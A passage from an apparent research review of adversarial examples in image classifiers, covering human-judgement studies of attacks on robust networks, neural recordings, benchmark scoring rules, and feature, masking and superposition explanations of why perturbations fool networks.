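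Attacks on a very robust model can therefore change what people see, even within the usual budget, but most don't. The published figures imply that the three people still labelled about 64% of these images correctly on average. About 284 images fooled the model and people in the same way, as in Fort's demonstration. They make up 11% of the successful attacks and less than 3% of the test set.

This doesn't directly contradict the converse, because a perturbation can contain recognisable features, such as faint antlers on a horse, without being strong enough to change the class. It does mean that a robust network's errors at 8/255 are mostly errors by human standards too.

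The study is limited by having only three judges, all of them on the team. The rule for validity depends only on answers to the attacked images, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would be right on 90.46% of all the attacked images, but this assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right. They note that the figure doesn't measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool them, since the attacker was trying to fool the network. It is still close to the ceiling of about 90% that they predict for ever-larger models with adversarial training.

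### Images on which robust networks disagree

If robustness came from learning the same categories as people, robust networks should agree with people on unfamiliar images as well as on slightly altered photographs. Testing this with random photographs would reveal little, because good networks mostly agree with people and with each other on them. If two networks are each right on 95% of 1,000 photographs, both are right on at least 900, and those photographs can't show which network is more like a person.

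When two networks give different answers, at least one must disagree with any given observer. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* describes using such disagreements, called "controversial stimuli", to separate models that otherwise seem equally good. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers. Their robust accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

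Searching pixel by pixel would not have worked well. In an earlier study on digits and CIFAR-10, people tended to side with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. But when two robust networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image. Labelling static as a frog is a mistake, but a classifier is trained only to tell frogs from other objects, and that training doesn't cover static.

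Reznik and colleagues therefore searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It turns a list of 128 random numbers and a set of class weights into a picture. For each image they chose two networks and two classes, say "lion" for network 1 and "golden retriever" for network 2. They then looked for the generator inputs that minimised

L = −log p₁(lion | x) − log p₂(retriever | x),

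where x is the resulting picture. The loss is small only if each network is confident in its own assigned class. The search adjusted the 128 numbers and the balance between the two class weights. It tried 22 candidates at a time, kept shifting towards the better ones and stopped after at most 500 rounds. It never used a gradient, so gradient masking couldn't affect it.

Reznik and colleagues used four networks, which form six pairs, and eight classes, including lions, frogs, race cars and container ships, which form 56 ordered pairs. For each combination of network pair and class pair, they ran eight searches and kept the three images on which the two networks disagreed most confidently, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. The first eight searches per combination supplied 991 of these, so such disagreements aren't hard to find.

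Sixty people judged 168 images each, and ten people saw each image. With no time limit, they chose between two classes, without knowing that these were two networks' answers, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Reznik and colleagues excluded four other participants for careless answers, using rules set in a pilot study.

| Who or what predicts a participant's choice | Images | Agreement |
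|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those designed with that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four networks | Those designed with two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All | 67.3% on average |
| One other participant | All | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine participants | All | 85.9% |

On the images designed with each network, a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0–86.8% of the time. People therefore weren't guessing, and unclear pictures didn't cause the gap between people and the networks. Even when all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain, each network matched their answers only about half the time.

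### What the 50% means

On each image the two networks give opposite answers, so a person's choice always agrees with exactly one of them. The average agreement over the four networks is therefore necessarily 50%. Two classifiers that differed from people only in a few rare cases would also average 50% if a search picked out exactly those cases, so the figures near 50% don't show how often the networks agree with people in general.

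However, the design did not force every network to score 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the networks, with a realistic amount of variation. That network agreed with the simulated people 85.5–87.9% of the time, so the other three would have had to average below 40%. In the real experiment, no network came out ahead. No single network has learned the human categories while the other three have not, and each confidently misclassifies many images that people agree on.

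The 17 other networks are a better measure of the gap, because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to make or select the images. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, and was on average 14 points lower than the agreement between two people (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

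Even this comparison puts the networks at some disadvantage. The search selected images that are difficult for robust ImageNet networks like these 17, but nobody searched for images that people would disagree about. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have blind spots too, which would be hard to find without access to a person's visual system. The 67.3% is best read as agreement on a difficult set of images, and it would surely be much higher on ordinary photographs.

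Across the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, which ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% under AutoAttack, or with clean accuracy or size. With only 17 networks, a correlation had to be about 0.5 or more to reach significance, so a weak relationship could still exist. All 17 were already robust, and people were earlier found to agree more with robust networks than with ordinary ones. Together, these results suggest that robust training improves agreement at first, but that further gains on the leaderboard add little.

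### How robust networks can steer people and still disagree with them

Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations generated using robust networks can change what people see, whereas Reznik and colleagues found that such networks often classify images differently from people. Both can be true, because a perturbation can make an image look more like a class to people even if the network's boundary for that class differs from theirs.

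Suppose an image has two features that people can recognise, a dog-like shape a and a dog-like texture b, with negative values meaning cat-like. People rely mostly on shape and see a dog when a + 0.2b > 0. The network weights the two equally and classifies the image as a dog when a + b > 0. Take a cat with a = −2 and b = 0. An attack on the network raises both features by the same amount. The network's classification changes once each feature has risen by 1, and people's judgement changes once each has risen by about 1.7. An attack allowed to go past 1.7 therefore fools people as well, and everything it adds to the image is meaningful to them.

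Suppose an image has a = 1 and b = −2, giving it the shape of a dog and the fur of a cat. People call it a dog because 1 − 0.4 is positive, but the network calls it a cat because 1 − 2 is negative. A search for images on which people and the network disagree finds ones like this. An attack with a large budget passes through the region of disagreement and ends up where both agree.

Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable close to the training photographs. Reznik and colleagues point out that their images don't have to be close to any photograph, so this training doesn't tell the network how to label them. Their result is therefore compatible with these networks' scores on RobustBench, and with the converse as a claim about what perturbations look like. It does rule out the stronger claim that a robust network must have learned roughly the function people use to label images.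 Fort and Lakshminarayanan argued that classifiers are fragile because their function differs from the human one, but the two can differ a good deal even in a fairly robust network.

### Recordings from the brain

Neuroscientists have found much the same combination by recording from neurons in monkeys. They fit a network to the neurons' responses to photographs, use it to design images that should make a neuron fire more or less, and then show the monkeys those images.

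*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one, using recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects and faces. The two networks predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then altered photographs using the feature accentuation method described earlier. In one monkey, the correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. When the researchers designed images on which the two networks disagreed, only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

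Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extended the comparison to five monkeys and ten networks. The adversarially trained networks steered neurons consistently, and their changes to the images looked like shapes, while those of other networks looked more like textures. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* adds that networks that fail to steer neurons consistently tend to make very fine-grained changes. Some of these networks can still predict which images designed with other networks will steer the neurons. Similarly, each of Reznik and colleagues' networks predicted responses better for images designed with the others, because a network's own search leads to images that the network gets wrong.

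McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs. Tiny perturbations could drastically change the responses that ordinary networks predicted, but perturbations designed on one such network mostly didn't work on another. Perturbations designed on robust networks carried over and looked meaningful. In an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's 2026 *Theory* session, the same researchers report that this improvement appeared only above a threshold of robustness. They also tested the perturbations on monkeys and on people in a scanner, and those from networks above the threshold worked better.

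A threshold would be hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and colleagues' network, whose gradients looked meaningful after training at only 1/255. But they judged the pictures by eye, and an image can look more dog-like to a researcher well before it changes a neuron's response or a stranger's answer. Perturbations made with Gaziv and colleagues' least robust trained network affected people less than those made with the others, which is consistent with the brain scans.

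In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), a network designed nearly imperceptible perturbations, some of which pushed a monkey's neurons beyond their normal range of activity. A perturbation can therefore have a large effect on neurons even when people barely notice it. The network also predicted larger effects than the neurons showed, much as it took larger perturbations to affect people than to affect the network.

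### Scoring attacks that also fool people

Robust accuracy credits a classifier f on an image x with label y only if f(x + δ) = y for every perturbation δ within the budget. Fort wants to excuse attacks that also change what people see. If h(x) is the class people see in an image, this amounts to replacing the fixed label with a human one:

f(x + δ) = h(x + δ) for every δ within the budget.

In principle this is a better definition, because a classifier should change its label from "sea" to "mountain" once the picture looks like a mountain. The new rule also counts it as an error when a classifier still outputs "horse" for an image that people now see as a deer, which the usual rule counts as correct.

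Bartoldson and colleagues' data show how much the choice of rule could matter for the most robust model. They recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark. Counting a model's mistake as correct only when most people make the same one would be closer to Fort's proposal.

| Treatment of the 2,629 successful attacks | Score |
|---|---|
| All count as failures | 73.71% |
| Shared mistakes count as correct | About 76.5% |
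| All invalid images removed | 79.49% |

Neither correction is complete, because both cover only images the model got wrong. Nobody checked the 7,371 others for cases where people's answers had changed and the model's had not, so the score could only go up. Removing images also makes models harder to compare, because an attack on another model would spoil different images.

The proposal would probably have only a modest effect on the multi-scale classifier's score, unless attacks on it fool people far more often than attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' model do. The classifier loses about 50 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attack. If people shared 11% of those errors, as they did for Bartoldson and colleagues' model, its accuracy under attack would rise from 14% to about 19%. If the proposal excused the full 28% of them, accuracy would rise to about 28%. The attacks may well fool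 people more often than these figures assume, but two images shown in a lecture are not enough evidence to tell.

Collecting human answers is laborious but possible. Testing one attack on one model takes nearly 16,000 judgements if three people label 2,629 images before and after the attack. Reznik and colleagues collected 10,080 for their experiment. A smaller check may be enough when the aim is only to confirm that an attack leaves the class intact. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled samples of 25 images overlaid with geometric patterns and were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a general framework for human evaluation of attacks with no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

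An AI model could replace human observers only if it judged the images as they do. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of Bartoldson and colleagues' attacked images correctly, well below the human average of about 64%. Newer models may do better, but they might also make the same mistakes as the classifier under attack, and the test would then fail to count those mistakes as errors.

The worst-case rule is a bigger problem than the cost. Even if one attack on an image fools people, the classifier still fails on that image if another perturbation within the budget would fool only the classifier. AutoAttack doesn't specifically search for such perturbations, because its objective doesn't penalize changing a person's answer. Finding them would require a usable approximation of h to guide the search, and people to check the results.

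## Feature-level explanations of adversarial examples

People recognise something in only some adversarial perturbations, so it is unclear what perturbations consist of. They might carry faint but real evidence for the wrong class, hide recognisable features under noise, or slightly change many unrelated features that a network stores on top of one another. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different expectations about an attack that has to fool every scale and layer.

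### Evidence that is real but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it points to the right class on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

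E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the class, but a small perturbation can make it misleading. Suppose the average blue value is 0.51 in photographs of ships and 0.49 in photographs of trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After scaling, blueness has a usefulness of 0.1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift every blue value by 0.031, or 0.31 standard deviations. This lowers the usefulness to −0.21, so blueness now indicates the wrong class on average.

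A feature can be brittle and still make sense to people, although Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Anyone can understand a blue tint, for example. A tint is also as coarse as a change can be, so it would appear at full strength in all four copies that the multi-scale classifier makes of an image.

Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task showed why an ordinary classifier would rely on such features. To test whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set. For each photograph, they took an unrelated training image and adjusted it until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the photograph. They gave the adjusted image the photograph's label, then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure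 with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |
| Originals, with adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images made an ordinarily trained network somewhat robust, though much less so than adversarial training does. The control used images rebuilt with the ordinary network. These mostly still looked like the unrelated images they started from, so their labels usually looked wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on them classified 88% of normal test photographs correctly.

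Ilyas and colleagues' best-known experiment supports the same point with standard attacks. They picked a target class for each training photograph, perturbed the photograph by at most 0.5 in the L2 norm until an ordinary network classified it as the target, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", with only the perturbation connecting it to that label. When they picked the targets at random, a new network trained on these images scored 63.3% on normal CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing.

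They also tried a fixed rule in which each class's target was the next class on the list. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would then label every dog in the test set as the next class. Even so, the new network scored 43.7%. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

Attacks on one network often fool another, which may be because networks trained on similar photographs learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with a ResNet50. The architectures that learned more from those images were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet50.

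### Why robust gradients would look meaningful

Ilyas and colleagues also use a simple mathematical model to explain the converse. Two classes form clouds of points centred on μ and −μ. Both clouds have the same variance in any given direction, but the variance can differ between directions. The most accurate classifier weights each direction in proportion to the difference between the classes divided by the variance. Suppose μ is 1 for shape and 0.1 for texture, and the variance is 1 for shape and 0.0025 for texture. Texture then gets 40 times the weight of shape, so the gradient points almost entirely along texture.

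Robust training acts as though the variances were larger. In this model it replaces a variance s with

s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4),

where c grows with the attacker's budget. With c = 1, the two variances become about 2.6 and 1.05, and the weights become 0.38 for shape and 0.095 for texture. The gradient now changes shape four times as much as texture. That is much closer to the real difference between the classes, which is ten to one, so following the gradient changes an image roughly as a change of class would.

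The example assumes that the fragile direction is a texture and the robust direction is a shape, but the mathematics does not require either direction to be recognisable to people.

### Leaks, copies and bugs

The mislabelled images supposedly contain no visible evidence for their new labels, but the perturbations could include faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces can explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy when the targets are random. This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. Leakage is a less natural explanation for the 43.7% score, because under the fixed rule, learning from the strong robust features in each image leads to wrong predictions, and the faint ones would have to outweigh them.

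Another objection is that training on one network's mistakes merely copies that network. Ilyas and colleagues, in a response printed with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, reply that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so the new network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but they say that this is their hypothesis. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they credit their critics with replicating and extending the results, and with finding ways to visualise useful non-robust features.

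The most important challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructed perturbations designed to fool one network without carrying over to others. A network trained on these perturbations doesn't learn to classify normal photographs, because the perturbations exploit a quirk of one network and contain no evidence about dogs or cats. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the quirks "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind of attack.

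Even if every non-robust feature were removed from the data, an attacker could still look for bugs in the model, and nothing suggests that attacks that exploit them would look meaningful to people.

If perturbations consist mostly of non-robust features, an attack that must fool every scale can no longer use features that exist only in fine detail. It can still use tints, lighting and other broad cues, many of which a perturbation of 8/255 can reverse. The perturbation should therefore become coarser, but people would see the target class in it only if they use the same broad cues. Having to fool every layer should change the perturbation less, because evidence that is useful to many separate networks should also be useful to many layers of one network. Attacks on the last layer mostly leave the middle of the same network unaffected (layer de-correlation), which fits this prediction poorly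 and may mean that layers at different depths rely on different evidence.

### Recognisable features under the noise

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that perturbations contain features people would recognise if noise didn't hide them. They suggest this partly explains the mislabelled-image experiment, which makes their argument a stronger version of Goh's objection. A new network trained on thousands of images with the same label could learn a cue too faint for a person to notice in any one image.

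To uncover the features, the researchers attacked 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, using 270 networks. For each photograph, they attacked ten slightly noisy copies on every network and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. Like averaging over a classifier's random noise, this preserves the part common to all the networks and divides the parts specific to each network by √270, or about 16.

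Twelve people then looked at each average, without the photograph, and chose from the 20 classes. For one standard untargeted attack, they named the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, excluding the best and worst scorer in each group, compared with 5% for guessing. Menn and colleagues didn't have the resources to test people on the other attacks or on single-network perturbations, so they tested a network that had taken no part in the attacks instead. It scored 56% on the same averages, 38% on averages from two other attacks, and about 5% on perturbations from a single network.

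The averaged perturbations also worked better as attacks. Menn and colleagues set every pixel value of each perturbation to +0.02 or −0.02, about 5/255, and tested the perturbations on four networks that had not contributed to the averages. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 13.2% with the averaged perturbations, but only to 63.3% with perturbations from a single ResNet50. That ResNet50 was one of the four test networks, and neither kind of perturbation was made using the other three, so the gap mostly reflects how well the perturbations transfer.

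### Masking and generation

In this test, people named the original class, not the class the networks switched to. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. The perturbation resembles a negative of the object, so adding it to the photograph lowers the object's contrast. If a shark's fin has a brightness of 0.30 against water at 0.50, a perturbation of 0.02 can lighten the fin to 0.32 and darken the water to 0.48. This reduces the contrast from 0.20 to 0.16, but people can still easily see the shark.

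A perturbation can therefore be recognisable when magnified without changing people's answers. It is interpretable under the usual definition, which includes features of the original class, but the argument for the hypothesis depends on changes that also fool people.

In the generation effect, the perturbation adds features of another class, as when a pear becomes two apples. It appears mainly in targeted attacks and is harder to uncover. The averaged perturbations gave a hen a larger, redder crest, making it look more like a cock. With a tiger as the target, they gave a Siamese cat orange fur and stronger stripes. But when the two classes have little in common, such as a car and a snake, each network makes the change differently and the features cancel in the average. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) had already given this explanation. Perturbations from different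 networks weaken the same parts of a car, but there are many ways to turn a car into a plane.

So the 80.7% figure is for masking. Generation is closer to what the hypothesis describes, but the evidence for it is a few examples from similar classes.

### Does the visible object do the work?

Menn and colleagues tested whether the recognisable part of a perturbation is also the part that fools networks. They split each averaged perturbation along a hand-drawn outline of the object and applied either the part inside the outline or the part outside it.

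| Part of the perturbation applied | Accuracy of the test networks |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| Outside the object | 60.6–69.0% |
| Inside the object | 32.2–37.0% |
| All of it (one attack) | 13.2% |

The ranges cover three attacks. The inside part did more damage even though the objects covered only 0.83 times as much area as the backgrounds. In a version without the noisy copies, the inside part reduced accuracy to 11.3% when the strength was raised to 0.1, but the outside part never reduced it below about 61%.

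This shows that perturbations work best on the object, which is what a classifier should rely on, but it doesn't establish that the recognisable pattern is responsible, because the region inside the outline also contains any remaining noise. A better control would shuffle the perturbation within the outline, keeping its area and strength the same but removing its resemblance to a shark. If the shuffled perturbation stopped fooling networks, that would show that the recognisable pattern matters.

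Other results suggest that the common part is not specific to one attack method. Perturbations made for the same photograph by different attacks had cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 when they came from a single network, and 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging. The negative of the object also appeared with attacks that use random search instead of gradients.

### Averaging over models and fooling many scales

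Menn and colleagues averaged the perturbations after each attack had finished, so no single attack had to fool all 270 networks. The recognisable part emerged because the networks had it in common. An attack on the multi-scale classifier also involves many predictors, but a single perturbation has to fool them together. The attack can do this by adding up a separate perturbation for each predictor, as the calculation with three de-correlated groups of layers showed. The result will look recognisable only if the predictors share a recognisable weakness that is easier to exploit than their separate ones.

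In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's argument, layer de-correlation therefore makes it harder to fool every layer at once but also leaves less shared structure for averaging to reveal. If the 54 layers were completely independent, averaging would shrink the parts they don't share by a factor of about 7, compared with about 16 for 270 networks. Real layers aren't independent, so the reduction would be smaller.

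Using four resolutions differs from averaging over networks because the coarse copies lose some kinds of noise altogether. Averaging selects for patterns that the networks are all sensitive to, which could include a fine checkerboard. That checkerboard would still vanish from the coarse copies, so requiring an attack to work at many scales selects for coarse patterns.

If this explanation is right, untargeted attacks on the multi-scale classifier should look like faint negatives of the original object. Targeted attacks should look like the target only when there is an obvious way to draw the target in the original image, so a pear should turn into an apple more recognisably than a car turns into a snake. To check this, researchers could sort successful attacks by how similar the original and target classes are. Attacks optimised over many transformations would be a useful comparison because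 they also have to work in many views, but on one network. These attacks sometimes resemble their targets.

### Superposition

The third explanation starts inside the network. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If fᵢ is the direction for feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, the activations are

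h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ.

A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition. When the network reads feature j by measuring h along its direction, it gets

fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summing over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from other features. A typical photograph activates only a few features at a time, so the interference is small and the network can learn to filter it out. An attacker can instead activate many features at once, all in directions that help the attack.

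Suppose 200 features each overlap the target feature by 0.05, and the attacker nudges each of them by 0.1. Each nudge adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the target's reading, so together they add 200 × 0.005 = 1.0, as much as if the target feature were fully present. If the nudges had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically change the reading by only √200 × 0.005, or about 0.07. This is one explanation for why networks tolerate random noise much better than attacks.

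The advantage of the 200 nudges depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Activating the target feature directly would take one change of 1.0. The nudges have a combined L2 length of √200 × 0.1, or about 1.4, so they require a slightly larger total change if every feature is equally hard to change. If the limit applies to each feature separately, as an L-infinity limit applies to each pixel value, the nudges need a limit only a tenth as large as the direct change does. The nudges may also be easier if the target feature is something like a tail, which takes a large change to draw.

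Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use the overlap between features inside a network to explain why perturbations look like noise. An attack that makes a network detect a tail might strengthen some fur, weaken a wheel and alter a patch of sky, because those features overlap with the tail feature, so a person who magnified the perturbation would see a jumble. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that robust networks are easier to interpret because their features overlap less.

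### Tests in toy models

Elhage and colleagues had proposed the link between superposition and attacks in 2022, using a toy network small enough for them to measure superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis used a version that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When most inputs are usually zero, features rarely interfere, and the network learns to pack more of them into the 20 units. Gorton and Lewis could therefore control superposition by changing how often each input was active. They trained 30 networks this way and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input.

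Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. With Elhage and colleagues' attack, the correlation was about 0.99. Under Gorton and Lewis's main attack, the one clear exception was that vulnerability dipped when features paired up in opposite directions. Changing how often inputs are active also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect.

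They then reversed the experiment and adversarially trained the toy networks, which reduced superposition. In one comparison, features in the ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much on average as those in the robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so it probably matters which features overlap as well as how many.

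Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier with an objectively correct answer. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the right label is the class with the most evidence in total. They can therefore recalculate the right label after an attack and tell whether the network was fooled or the class really changed. The network has to pass evidence about k classes through m hidden dimensions, using an encoder Wₑ and one readout direction w for each class. The best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k points along

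δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

The perturbations that projected gradient descent found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. Because the network is linear, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so an attack that follows gradients should agree with it whether or not features overlap.

The result was more telling when Stevinson and colleagues removed the overlap by giving the hidden layer a dimension for each class. They found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tested. Every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the right answer. Under the hypothesis, a robust image classifier would behave the same way, except that human judgement, rather than an equation, would determine the right answer.

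They also found that attacks transfer between networks whose features overlap in similar ways. Transfer rates rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features the same way. This could also explain layer de-correlation, since early and late layers store different features with different overlaps.

### Tests in image classifiers

No one can list all the features in a real image classifier, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations using only a few entries from a large dictionary of learned directions. They use these entries as proxies for the classifier's features.

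Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. The autoencoder reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately with the same number of entries, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They can't think of another change in the network that would lower the error, but robust networks' activations may vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlapped.

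They also counted how many dictionary entries each image activated. In the last group of layers, a normal photograph activated 126 on average, and one attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. They expected an increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But a one-step attack activated only 128, and in earlier layers both kinds of attack raised the count by less than 50%.

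Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the dictionary. If entry i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four entries with equal shares count as four effective features, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

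If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the number of effective features, but it did so only when the task was hard for the network. The number fell by up to 60% in small networks and on ten-class problems, but it rose, sometimes doubling, when networks with spare capacity were trained on simple problems. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers.

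The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 may have had too little capacity. In that case, adversarial training would reduce superposition, according to Bereska and colleagues' account. Counting effective features also doesn't measure how harmfully they overlap, so a robust network could store more features but arrange them to overlap less harmfully. If that is the explanation, the amount of superposition is a poor guide to robustness.

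Stevinson and colleagues came closer to controlling superposition in an image classifier. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack that changed the classification from truck to car would affect the scores of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In two dimensions, though, raising the car score and lowering the truck score leaves little freedom for the other scores to vary. They also did not test whether less overlap made these transformers more robust.

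| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis, toy networks | Superposition, through how often inputs are active | Robustness |
| Gorton and Lewis, toy networks | Robustness, through adversarial training | Superposition, exactly |
| Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18 | Robustness, through adversarial training | Autoencoder error, as a proxy for superposition |
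| Bereska and colleagues, several networks | Robustness, through adversarial training | Effective features, as a proxy for superposition |
| Stevinson and colleagues, toy classifier | Superposition, through the width of a layer | Robustness |
| Stevinson and colleagues, vision transformers | Superposition, through the width of a layer | The pattern of attacks |

The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, but say they haven't shown it to be necessary. If a network has other weaknesses, an attacker will use whichever one needs the smallest perturbation.

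Of the explanations so far, superposition gives the least reason to expect recognisable attacks on a multi-scale classifier. Each layer has its own overlapping features, so an attack on all the layers adds together a jumbled perturbation for each one, and the sum is still jumbled.

Superposition gives a reason to expect some robustness from a classifier that actually forces attacks to be coarse. If the network's gradient resembles independent noise, the part that the 48 numbers in the 4×4-pixel copy can express is only √(48/3,072), or one eighth, as long as the whole gradient. An attacker restricted to that copy's patches of colour would need a perturbation about eight times as large for the same effect. But that perturbation would be sixteen squares of arbitrary colour, so the classifier would be more robust without its attacks being interpretable.

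### Attacks built from recognisable parts

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) searched for attacks that people could describe, rather than analysing noisy perturbations. They changed the activations inside an image generator, BigGAN, instead of the pixels of a photograph, so the search could only produce the kinds of shapes and textures that BigGAN draws. In the most successful version, BigGAN generated a square patch, which they pasted over a sixteenth of each photograph.

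The search minimised

L = L_attack + L_appearance,

averaged over many photographs, positions and transformations. L_attack is small when the classifier, an ordinary ResNet50, chooses the target class. L_appearance always penalises fine, rapidly changing patterns. For "disguised" attacks it also rewards patches that look realistic and resemble some definite class other than the target. These patches fooled the classifier more effectively than pixel-by-pixel patches trained in the same way. Casper and colleagues printed ten of the best and photographed each beside nine objects, and the classifier's average confidence in the target class was still 31%.

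Casper and colleagues then asked whether a patch's effect came from its visible content or from some hidden pattern. Patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the classifier associated a bee plus coloured balls with a fly. They tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confident that the picture showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly.

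This is a strong kind of evidence, because a traffic light in an ordinary photograph can't contain a perturbation that someone calculated for this network, so the recognisable content must be what fools it. But Casper and colleagues chose which objects to try by looking at the patches, tried up to ten pictures for most attacks, and show the six photographs out of 50 on which each attack worked best. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

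These attacks can't show that attacks on the ResNet50 "typically" look interpretable, and they don't disprove the hypothesis, because the generator and the appearance penalty made them look interpretable. Summing resolutions similarly made attacks on ordinary classifiers recognisable. The feature-level attacks also have no perturbation budget, so they provide little evidence about robust accuracy at 8/255.

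These examples show that the word "interpretable" is ambiguous. A person can easily describe the traffic light, but it doesn't look like a fly, and the bee still looks like a bee. If a classifier's attacks all looked like this, they would all be interpretable in the everyday sense, but the classifier would still be making mistakes that no person would make. The argument for the hypothesis works only if attacks resemble the target class to people, rather than just being recognisable as something.

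The same example raises a problem for the all-scales claim. On a CIFAR image, a patch covering a sixteenth of the area is eight pixels wide, so it can fill one pixel of the 4×4 copy. An object of that size appears at every resolution, and if a classifier has learned to associate the object with the wrong class, requiring the attack to work at every scale won't remove the mistake.

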